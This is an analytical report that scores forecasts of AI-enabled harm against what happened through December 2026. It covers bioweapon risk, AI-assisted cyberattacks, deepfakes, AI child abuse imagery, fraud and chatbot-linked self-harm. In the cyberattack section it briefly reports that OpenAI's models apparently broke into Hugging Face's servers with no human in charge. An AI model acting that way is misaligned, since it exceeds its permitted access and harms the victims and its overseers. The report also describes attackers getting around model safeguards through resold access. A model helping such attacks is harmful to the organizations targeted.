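Transformer reported in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had taken place. Later accounts that year still treat one as possible. In August, for instance, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) described a RAND report that called such weapons a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk. There is no publicly known case through December of a model helping someone carry out a biological attack or come close to one. A foiled plot is harder to rule out than an attack, because police may keep a suspect's chatbot conversations secret until a trial, and a failed attempt may never be noticed.

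The absence of attacks is weak evidence about the risk from chatbots, because attacks were almost as rare before chatbots existed. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and hardly any of the recipients have carried out an attack. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been too few attacks to say whether a lack of knowledge holds people back. A better chatbot could change a great deal if attacks are rare mainly because the few people who want to carry them out can't, but it would change little if the main reason is that so few people want to.

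### Scores by link and by claim

| Link | Models of 2023 | Models of mid-2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows enough | Some steps, unreliably | Outscores experts on several tests |
| Answers despite safeguards | Sometimes | Sometimes, with stronger safeguards |
| Improves plans beyond the internet | No clear effect in small studies | Yes, though the best plans still had flaws |
| Improves novices' laboratory work | No public trial of useful size | No large effect in mid-2025; no public repeat with 2026 models |
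| Helps with materials, secrecy and release | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Contributes to an attack | No known case | No known case |

The claims as people made them then score as follows.

| Question | Chatbots of 2023 | Models two to three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | GPT-4 and other public chatbots | The most capable models of mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Which user | People with little or no laboratory training | Many people who lacked the specialist knowledge |
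| What harm, how large | Wide access to pandemic agents; no number of attacks or victims | Many more people able to mount a large-scale attack; no number |
| By when | No date stated; end of 2024 inferred | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| Under what safeguards | Those of the public chatbots | None adequate; the forecast applies only if guardrails are missing |
| How likely | "Will" | "Substantial risk" |
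| Outcome | Not borne out | Untested |

The score in the first column is for the MIT claim. Anyone could use the chatbots, two controlled studies found no clear advantage over the internet, and nobody is known to have used the access that the claim described. The studies were small and could have missed a slight benefit, but a slight benefit would not have made pandemic agents widely accessible. RAND's October 2023 report correctly claimed that chatbots could produce concerning text, but it gets no score because it left the question of harm open.

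Amodei's forecast was largely accurate about models' knowledge. Models went from filling in some steps unreliably to outscoring specialists at about the time he predicted in his testimony, and sooner than most of the surveyed experts expected. His phrase "all the missing pieces" was too strong for mid-2025, when models without their usual filters gave novices in a trial little measurable help in completing the laboratory work. Nobody has published an equivalent trial of the models of mid-2026.

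The forecast of harm is untested because it assumed there would be no guardrails, and companies, including Anthropic, added them. We don't know whether their filters stopped anyone. Nobody can enforce safeguards on open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only months, so it will be harder to cite guardrails as the reason if the next forecast of this kind doesn't come true.

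## Tracing harm to the models warned about: AI-assisted cyberattacks

Biological attacks are too rare to count, but cyberattacks happen every day. Criminals were breaking into hospitals and banks long before chatbots existed, so even a steep rise in attacks does not prove that the warnings about AI were right. Anyone checking those warnings also has to establish what caused the rise, which is called attribution. Security investigators usually use that word for finding out who was behind an attack, but here it also includes finding out what tools the attackers used.

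A warning gets full credit only if attacks rose above their earlier level, were of the kind it described, and depended on the model in question or one about as capable. The last condition is the hardest to check. A criminal can use AI without depending on it, for example to correct the spelling in a ransom note that he would have sent anyway. Victims seldom know what software the attacker had, and an AI company's records cover only the models it hosts.

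### The first predictions after ChatGPT

Two months after ChatGPT's release, the software company BlackBerry surveyed 1,500 IT and security managers in North America, Britain and Australia. BlackBerry (2023) reported that 51 per cent of them expected a successful cyberattack "credited to ChatGPT" in less than a year, and 78 per cent within two years. Among the 500 British managers, 48 per cent expected one within a year, according to the announcement that Information Security Buzz published.

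BlackBerry sells security products, so it benefits when IT managers are nervous. Still, the prediction specifies a model and a deadline, and most warnings don't include both. The percentages are the share of managers who expected an attack, not how likely those managers thought it was, which could have been anything from just over half to near certainty.

The managers' prediction of a successful attack credited to ChatGPT came true within the year, so its score is "borne out". In December 2023 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that police had arrested four people over an attack on a company in Hangzhou. The suspects admitted using ChatGPT to improve their ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. But this was one attack on one company, and the four might well have managed it without a chatbot. The prediction was also very unlikely to fail, because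 so many people used ChatGPT that some of them were almost certain to be criminals.

### Judgements with probabilities attached

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has made predictions that are much more useful to someone checking them against what happened. Its analysts use classified intelligence as well as public evidence, and they take their probability words from a fixed scale, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) yardstick.

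| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | About 55–75% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more |

Some of these terms imply a higher probability than they do in ordinary speech. A "realistic possibility" is nearly an even chance, and about three in ten of the events an analyst calls "unlikely" should happen. Even a good analyst will sometimes be wrong about something "almost certain". If an analyst made ten independent judgements at 95 per cent, the chance that all ten were right would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

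The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, dated 24 January 2024, covers the following two years. It warns about tools that attackers were already using and forecasts better ones, assuming no major breakthrough in AI. Some of its judgements are reassuring, and calling those "borne out" means that the reassurance was right.

| Judgement of January 2024 | Probability word | Evidence | Score |
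|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | More serious incidents, but AI's share unknown | Borne out in part |
| Attackers mainly improve existing methods | Stated flatly | Public cases fit | Borne out |
| AI makes phishing and the scouting of targets more effective and harder to detect | Almost certain | Fluent messages, but no clear surge in phishing in the early figures | Borne out in part |
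| More advanced uses appear before 2025 | Unlikely | No well-documented case until 2025 | Borne out |
| Any help with malicious software goes only to attackers who are already capable | Highly likely | A novice sold ransomware made with AI | Too vague to score |
| AI contributes to the ransomware threat | Likely | Known cases, total effect unknown | Borne out in part |
| Capable groups sell AI tools to anyone who will pay, in 2025 and beyond | Almost certain | By 2026, resellers offered illegal access to models | Borne out in part |

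Serious attacks on Britain did increase. The NCSC's annual review for 2025 counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August, up from 89 the year before. But that count covers attacks of every sort, so it doesn't show how many needed AI. The NCSC also did not specify in its first judgement how large the increase would be. Even a small increase would make the judgement correct, so the NCSC took little risk in calling it almost certain.

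Anthropic had better evidence of how attackers used AI because it had their conversations with Claude, which outside investigators almost never see. In August 2025 it reported that one criminal had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Another had sold ransomware that Anthropic thought they could not have written without Claude. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted about 30 organizations and broken into a few, with Claude doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people making the main decisions. These reports also served to advertise how capable Anthropic's models were.

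The NCSC's assessment is inconsistent about people like the ransomware seller. The NCSC wrote in the text that any help with malicious software would go to attackers who were already capable, but in the accompanying table it predicted moderate help for novices and only minimal help for organized criminals. The case fits the table and contradicts the text, so it could count for or against the NCSC's prediction.

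### Anthropic withholds a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected these abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people with no interest in using them safely. It warned that without safeguards they could make attacks of all kinds "much more frequent and destructive", and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

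Anthropic gave neither a number of victims nor a deadline. Nolan (2026) reported a more specific concern in *Fortune*, that the model might make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely in 2026, so the end of that year is a fair deadline for judging the warning.

The evidence for the capability claim was unusually strong. Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance. These findings are better evidence than a benchmark score because the flaws were in software that people use, and the developers could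 confirm and fix them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that it could later prove what it had known without revealing the details to attackers.

This evidence supports only the first steps from capability to harm. Anthropic had not tested whether criminals could get the model to help them, or whether they had been short of flaws to exploit.

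Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, could use it to search their own systems for vulnerabilities. So could more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Early reactions from outside were favourable, though some people suspected hype. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). A day later, Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project a consequential breakthrough and a departure from how companies had released such models before. These opinions about the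 decision are reasonable, but they are not evidence about the harm, since nobody could have observed any yet.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of the same class for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from regarding no existing safeguards as sufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic still warned that people could misuse the model "to cause serious damage" if it had no safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* reported that the public version had restrictions on hacking and sensitive biology, and that the Glasswing partners got an upgraded model, Mythos 5. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals whose work the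 restrictions hindered.

OpenAI took nine months to publish GPT-2's full model files, which anyone could then download and keep. Anthropic offered Fable 5 only through hosted services, so it could still monitor for misuse and ban users.

### The autumn of 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued an alert that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. That November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quoted the alert's warning that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

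The number of known software flaws rose first. More than 100,000 were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI and found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent.

A steady share still means more exploited flaws when the total number of flaws grows. If attackers exploit 1.4 per cent of 100,000 flaws, they are exploiting about 1,400, whereas the same share of the 2025 total, which was under 50,000, is less than 700. However, attackers did not exploit a larger share, even though AI could have helped them do so. Neither number is a count of victims, because one flaw can let attackers into a single company or ten thousand.

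On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin reported that officials saw the surge in known flaws as a sign that the transformation had begun, though experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), which also reports that organizations in several sectors had suffered incidents. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC's blog post of 24 November, dates the rise to September. The attackers paired automated software, originally built for authorized security testing, with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

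The rise had therefore been under way for about two months when experts reportedly had not seen one. The two statements could both be true. Exploitation may have increased by less than the number of known flaws, and attackers who replace older tools with AI add to the count of AI-assisted attacks without adding to the total. But judging the warnings quickly is risky, because victims take time to notice a break-in and agencies take time to collect the reports, so early statistics may miss attacks that have already happened.

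Figures from Japan suggest that total attacks rose too. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from under seven to about 52. Attackers switching tools cannot explain such an increase. But a single break-in at a company that serves many others might explain part of it, because each customer may file its own report. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but that is weaker evidence than an investigator's finding in each case.

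On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (Newsweek, 2026). The dates roughly match the British and Japanese ones. Victims in Japan have to file reports whether or not they suspect AI, so a bias towards seeing AI would not explain the number of reports there, though a summer of warnings could have given agencies in all three countries that bias.

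### The attackers' models and methods

There is no public evidence that anyone used Claude Mythos Preview in these attacks. The attackers seem to have relied mostly on models that were cheap and easy to get, though Martin does not name the models in his account of the NCSC's findings. Open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so attackers in September may well have used a weaker model than the one Anthropic had withheld in April. Resold access is harder to judge, because it could include a strong closed model whose safeguards the attacker had avoided.

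If so, the harm did not depend on Mythos Preview, the model the warning was about. This supports Anthropic's broader claim that such abilities would spread, and suggests that withholding the model could not have prevented it.

The NCSC judged that the AI did help the attackers. Compared with people working without AI, the automated systems were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw. The AI helped by doing ordinary things more often and more cheaply, which required no greater skill.

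The attacks were also "noisy", as the NCSC put it, and so easy to detect. Defenders probably noticed most of them on systems that anyone was monitoring, which makes the count more complete. The count could still miss quieter attacks by more careful groups, if there were any.

### Scoring the second British assessment

The autumn's events make it possible to score most of the predictions in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025. The scores are provisional because "to 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year.

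| Judgement of May 2025 | Probability word | Position in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the frequency and intensity of threats | Almost certain | Clear rise in frequency, no good measure of intensity | Borne out in part |
| The increase comes from existing methods, not novel ones | Highly likely | The NCSC saw no novel weaknesses | Borne out |
| More states and criminals gain AI tools for intrusion | Highly likely | Cheap open models and resold access | Borne out |
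| Attackers exploit known flaws faster and hit more systems that lack the fixes | Almost certain | Both reported in 2026 | Borne out |
| A divide opens between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that are more vulnerable | Almost certain | No agreed measure of keeping pace | Too vague to score |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Depends on how well defences keep up | Untested |
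| Someone develops fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely | In doubt | Untested |

The NCSC's judgement about speed has some independent support, though it comes from someone whose business depends on security flaws. Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter who now runs a company in the field, was interviewed by Thompson (2026) in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*. She said that by the time a company issues a fix, attackers have on average been exploiting the flaw for seven days.

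The last judgement in the table may turn out to be the NCSC's least accurate. The agency wrote that skilled attackers would need to "remain in the loop". That matches the Chinese group that Anthropic exposed in 2025, because people made the main decisions. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. That case matches much less well, because apparently no human attacker was in charge. It is debatable whether the break-in was "advanced" and covered every stage of an attack. Even if so, one such event would not discredit a judgement of "unlikely". The NCSC also warned in the same assessment that "technical surprise is likely".

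Its overall record is good. In both assessments it correctly predicted more of the same kinds of attack. It was strongest on the direction of change and on who would get the tools, and weakest on the size of any change, which it hardly tried to predict.

### The November outages

A week of failures in the United States in mid-November shows how easily a checker could blame the wrong cause. Microsoft's services went down for about a day. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Then United Airlines, Chase Bank and a classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble.

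Thompson considered three explanations for the failures. A coordinated AI attack could have caused them. Engineers could have broken things while rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. Or outages could have been no more common than usual, and nervous journalists could have been reporting more of them.

An attack is the least likely explanation. Backus (2026) reported in *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress these were separate outages associated with "maintenance and technical changes". The third explanation is the easiest to test, by comparing the number of outages, not headlines, with the number in the same weeks of earlier years.

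Thompson favoured rushed fixes as the explanation, as did Tangermann (2026) in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, which relayed a *Washington Sun* report that banks and the NSA had told Congress the same. "Admit" was too strong, because the report relied on three anonymous sources and was contradicted by the official explanations from the aviation agency, JPMorgan and the NSA, as Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026) pointed out. A week later, a named source, Bank of America chief executive Brian Moynihan, blamed recent banking glitches on security fixes that banks were making in real time because of AI, according to Betz (2026) in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. The explanation is therefore fairly well supported for some of the banks' problems but unproven for the grounded flights.

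If rushed fixes did cause several of the outages, AI would have contributed to real disruption. But the warnings were about attackers, and these outages would be accidents caused by defenders. They belong in the record as a consequence of finding flaws faster than anyone can safely repair them, separate from the damage done by AI-assisted attacks.

### What the attacks cost

The losses from the autumn attacks are much harder to establish than the number of incidents. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. A foothold may cost the victim nothing or lead to an expensive theft months later. One of the automated tools was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, but the victim's prominence doesn't show that the loss was large.

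Estimates of worldwide cybercrime losses are too rough to show how much AI has added. Anthropic suggested that cybercrime might cost around $500 billion a year, but acknowledged that the figure is hard to estimate. If AI-assisted attacks added 5 per cent, the extra $25 billion would be well within the error of such an estimate. The evidence available in early December supports the claim that AI made attacks more frequent, but does not yet support any particular claim about how much more people lost.

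### Whether nine weeks helped

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. The best argument that this worked is that the partners maintain software used by billions of people, so each flaw they fixed protected far more than their own networks. Developers had already fixed the three flaws that Anthropic described in April. If Anthropic had started selling an unrestricted version that month, criminals could have searched for the same flaws at the same time, and the rise that began in September might have begun in the spring. This is plausible but can't be tested.

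However, developers fixed flaws much more slowly than AI found them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI found. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent were marked as fixed after some seven months. Developers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger, and may have sensibly fixed the worst ones first. Even so, a nine-week delay was short for the amount of repair work it was meant to allow.

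A fix also protects only those who install it. According to Martin, the NCSC found that even hackers with links to states often got in because victims had been slow to install an existing fix. Giving Apple and Microsoft access to Mythos Preview did little for the organizations that suffered in the autumn, which mostly needed to take steps that security experts had recommended for years. The delay probably gave some useful time to protect the most important software, but almost none to protect badly run networks.

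The safeguards on Fable 5 may have mattered more than the delay, because they stayed in place after the release. They may be one reason that attackers turned to open models and illegal resellers, but low prices alone would be enough to explain that, and the public evidence is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Scores for volume, novelty and catastrophe

| Question | More attacks | New kinds of attack | Catastrophe |
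|---|---|---|---|
| Which model | Commercial and open models that attackers could get | Models that states train on their own collections of malicious software | Claude Mythos Preview and others as capable |
| Which user | Criminals and states | Highly capable states | Anyone who gains such a model, including hostile states |
| What harm, how large | More frequent intrusions; no size stated | Malicious software that current filters miss; no number of victims | Large-scale attacks with severe effects on economies, public safety or national security |
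| By when | 2027 | January 2026 | End of 2026, from Nolan's report |
| Under what safeguards | Those on commercial models, none that a maker can enforce on open ones | None, since states would train their own | None adequate; the warning applies if safeguards are missing |
| How likely | "Almost certainly" | A "realistic possibility" that states had enough data | "Could" |
| Outcome | Borne out | Untested | Untested |

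The frequency half of the NCSC's May 2025 judgement belongs in the first column. The agency never said how large the increase would be, but the British report and the Japanese figures both describe a nontrivial one. The Five Eyes alert deserves partial credit. The rise began about three months after it, which fits the alert's timescale of "months", but no one has yet documented a "fundamental" transformation. Horne's warning of an unprecedented rise is a month old, which is too recent to score.

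The warning in the second column comes from the NCSC's January 2024 assessment. It is untested because software designed to escape detection is hard to count. The broader claim that AI would soon give ordinary criminals new kinds of attack would be rated "not borne out". Defenders had many AI-assisted attacks to examine in autumn 2026, and the NCSC found familiar weaknesses in all of them.

By early December, no publicly known attack had done damage on the scale that Anthropic described as possible. The deadline was still weeks away, and Anthropic had warned of this harm only if safeguards were missing, then built some. The warning will be easier to judge once open models, which lack those safeguards, clearly match Mythos Preview.

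## Looking for harms that drew less alarm

A researcher looking for harms that few people warned about has to start with complaints, victim surveys and lawsuits, then find the earliest clear warning of each harm and check how much attention that warning got.

This search is also biased. Because it starts from harms that happened, nearly every warning it finds will have been right. It can show that people overlooked something, but not how often obscure warnings come true, since hardly anyone looks for obscure warnings about harms that never happened.

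Four harms are worth checking this way: sexual deepfakes of adults, AI-made child abuse imagery, fraud with cloned voices and faces, and chatbot conversations linked to self-harm or delusion.

### Sexual deepfakes of adults

The earliest clear warning backed by numbers came from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that was building detection tools and so stood to gain from concern about fakes. In June and July 2019 it counted the deepfake videos it could find online. Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) gives a total of 14,678, of which 96 per cent were pornographic. The four largest deepfake pornography sites had drawn more than 134 million views. Every pornographic video Deeptrace found was of a woman, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

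Tech Times (2019) reported that Henry Ajder, who led the research, complained that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" while many people forgot that pornography was already harming a lot of women. The count of deepfake videos made the news, but SouthGATV's *The number of deepfake videos online is spiking. Most are porn* also observed that much of the coverage of deepfakes had been about political information warfare. Ajder was describing a harm already under way, so the prediction that it would grow is an inference.

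In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in real photographs or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Their newspaper, the *New York Times*, ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and staff checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that 65 per cent, or about three million, were sexualized images of women, men or children.

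The higher estimate counts people in swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the estimate also takes no account of what users had typed. It therefore includes invented people as well as real ones. Neither method could establish who had consented. But if only a tenth of the images in the lower estimate were edits of real women who had not agreed, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. This comparison covers only volume, because those videos were generally more explicit than a bikini edit.

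X limited image creation to some paying users on 8 January and barred edits of real people in revealing clothing the following week. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled public conversations from 19 February to 27 March. In about 3 per cent of the 50,000 in which Grok made an image, it still sexualized a real person without consent. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. The drop from 41 to 3 per cent exaggerates the improvement, because Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition, counting a conversation only if the user had asked for such an image of a real person and Grok had complied.

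Fontana and colleagues also have a good explanation for the January surge. An abuser used to need a special tool, a photograph to upload, a private place to make the fake and somewhere else to publish it. On X, an abuser needed only to post one public reply.

Surveys count people instead of images, and their figures are more modest. In a survey of adults in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of deepfake pornography (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, 2024). *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), which covered more than 16,000 adults, found that altered images were the least common form of image-based sexual abuse. So far, AI has added to an older and larger problem of people taking and sharing real images without permission.

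A later survey by Umbach's group asked 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States about their own behaviour. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that 3.2 per cent admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes, while 1.4 per cent admitted doing so with images altered by other means. This is some evidence of uplift, though a few of the first group might otherwise have used ordinary editing software. Surprisingly, among respondents who shared such images, more said the images showed men (56 per cent) than women (41 per cent). Deeptrace had counted what strangers watch on public sites, whereas the survey also covers images people send round of someone they know, most often a current or former partner, nearly all of which a count of websites would miss.

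### AI-made child abuse imagery

In June 2023 researchers at Stanford University and Thorn, a child-protection charity, published an early and clear warning. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM* says that sexual images of adults indistinguishable from photographs were "likely to be common in the very near future". It adds that people were already using the same open models to make images of child abuse, so extending the forecast to those images is a small inference.

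The best-known figures on what followed are misleading. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American tip line, received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and contained nothing investigators could act on.

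For six months, journalists and senators took the 485,000 "Generative AI" reports from the first half of 2025 as evidence of a flood of AI-made child abuse images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them after scanning its AI training data for copies of known abuse images, and by its own account none concerned AI-made material. It had also deliberately set its scanner loosely, so many of the matches were false. The total had risen because of increased searching. In January 2026, after Bloomberg had uncovered Amazon's scanning, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* how the mistake had spread. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for quite different reasons.

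About 400,000 reports came from sources other than Amazon, and these are also mixed. More than 7,000 concerned users who made or possessed AI-generated abuse images, and more than 30,000 concerned attempts to make them from an uploaded file and a written request. In another 145,000, users had uploaded a file to an AI tool or altered one without entering any text. About 133,000 reports did not explain what the AI had done. NCMEC's own staff also identified more than 158,000 AI-made images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025, while the companies that sent the reports had labelled only about 11,000.

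The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, looks at the images themselves, which makes its counts more reliable. It found 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, up 14 per cent, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos alone rose from 13 to 3,440, as IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports, so still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives 6,310 still images for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

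The IWF searches for material as well as taking reports from the public, so its totals depend partly on where its analysts look. AI-made images are also still a very small part of what it finds. It had 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2025, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). That is about 0.16 per cent of the 311,610 reports it confirmed that year, though one report can contain many images.

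These counts can't measure how many children are affected, because classmates share many fakes privately, but surveys can give a better estimate. UNICEF announced in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been the subject of sexual deepfakes within a year, a total that must have been extrapolated from a sample. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* reports on a representative survey of nearly 1,900 people aged 16 to 18 in Australia, in which more than one in four cases of image-based abuse involved AI.

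British children made 420 reports of faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. Total submissions to the reporting service, for images of every kind, rose 66 per cent in 2025, according to CEOP Education's *IWF Annual Report 2025*, so part of the increase in reports of faked images may be because more children have heard of the service.

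### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Fraud is the weakest example of an overlooked harm. In 2019, Ajder complained that people talked too much about politics and fraud. The same week, Fortune (2019) reported emerging evidence of scammers using deepfakes to defraud businesses, but did not forecast how large the losses would become.

The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its figures for 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. That was about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake social media profiles and identity documents in this category, as well as cloned voices and faces.

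The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. The difference may reflect the type of fraud involved rather than AI making scams more lucrative. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI losses came from investment fraud. Investment fraud cost victims more than any other type of crime in the FBI's figures, with or without AI.

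The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, and they probably are, since a victim who falls for a good voice clone may never learn that the voice was fake. But a complaint that mentions AI doesn't necessarily describe a fraud that depended on it. Con artists were impersonating bank managers and grandchildren long before they could clone a voice. One year of data is also too little to show a trend, and a rise in the 2026 figures may partly reflect victims who have learned to mention AI.

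### Self-harm and delusion

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was horrified that users believed it understood them, and argued in the 1970s that computers should not take on certain tasks. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, gave the clearest warning about modern chatbots. In *WIRED* in December 2022, he predicted that the first chatbot-related death would occur in 2023, perhaps by suicide, and expected that the cause would be hard to prove.

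Within months a Belgian man took his own life after weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which ran on the open model GPT-J. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot. Marcus wrote in April 2023 that the man was already vulnerable and that nobody could fully establish the cause, but that the chatbot had answered clear signs of danger in a way no competent therapist would. He rejected the comparison with people who had killed themselves after reading books, because he thought the scale of chatbots and the intimacy people develop with them mattered. He expected more such incidents, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands".

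The warning got a fair amount of attention. A Belgian minister called the death a serious precedent, and that September the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *Will AI make us crazy?* (2023). Yet Marcus himself ranked this harm below misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs.

In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, Marcus later counted at least eight wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and pointed to press reports of users whom chatbots had apparently led into delusions. A lawsuit contains one side's allegations, and lawyers naturally quote the worst passages from the chat logs. The logs are still unusually good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, though much poorer evidence of what would have happened without it.

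The number of suicides among users doesn't show whether a chatbot raises or lowers the risk either. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 would die by suicide in a year whether or not they used it. That is 10,000 deaths a year, and many of those people will have talked to the chatbot about their troubles. If it raised the risk by 5 per cent, 500 more users would die, and nobody could tell those deaths from the other 10,000 by reading news reports. If it lowered the risk by 5 per cent, it would save 500 people, whose families would have no reason to sue. A company could get better evidence by introducing a new way of handling distressed users to a random half of them first, then comparing how the two halves fared. The evidence on delusions is even thinner, because the reports describe individual cases and not how common they are.

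### Features these harms share

The four harms resemble one another in some ways that set them apart from most of the loudly predicted ones.

| Harm | Needs no rare skill | Hits individuals | Rewards the offender at once | Adds up from many cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child abuse imagery | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI-enabled fraud | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
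| Self-harm and delusion | Yes | Yes | There is no offender | Yes |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Mostly | Mostly organizations | Often | Yes |
| Election deepfakes | Yes | Candidates and voters | No | Not usually |
| Biological attacks | No | No | No | No |

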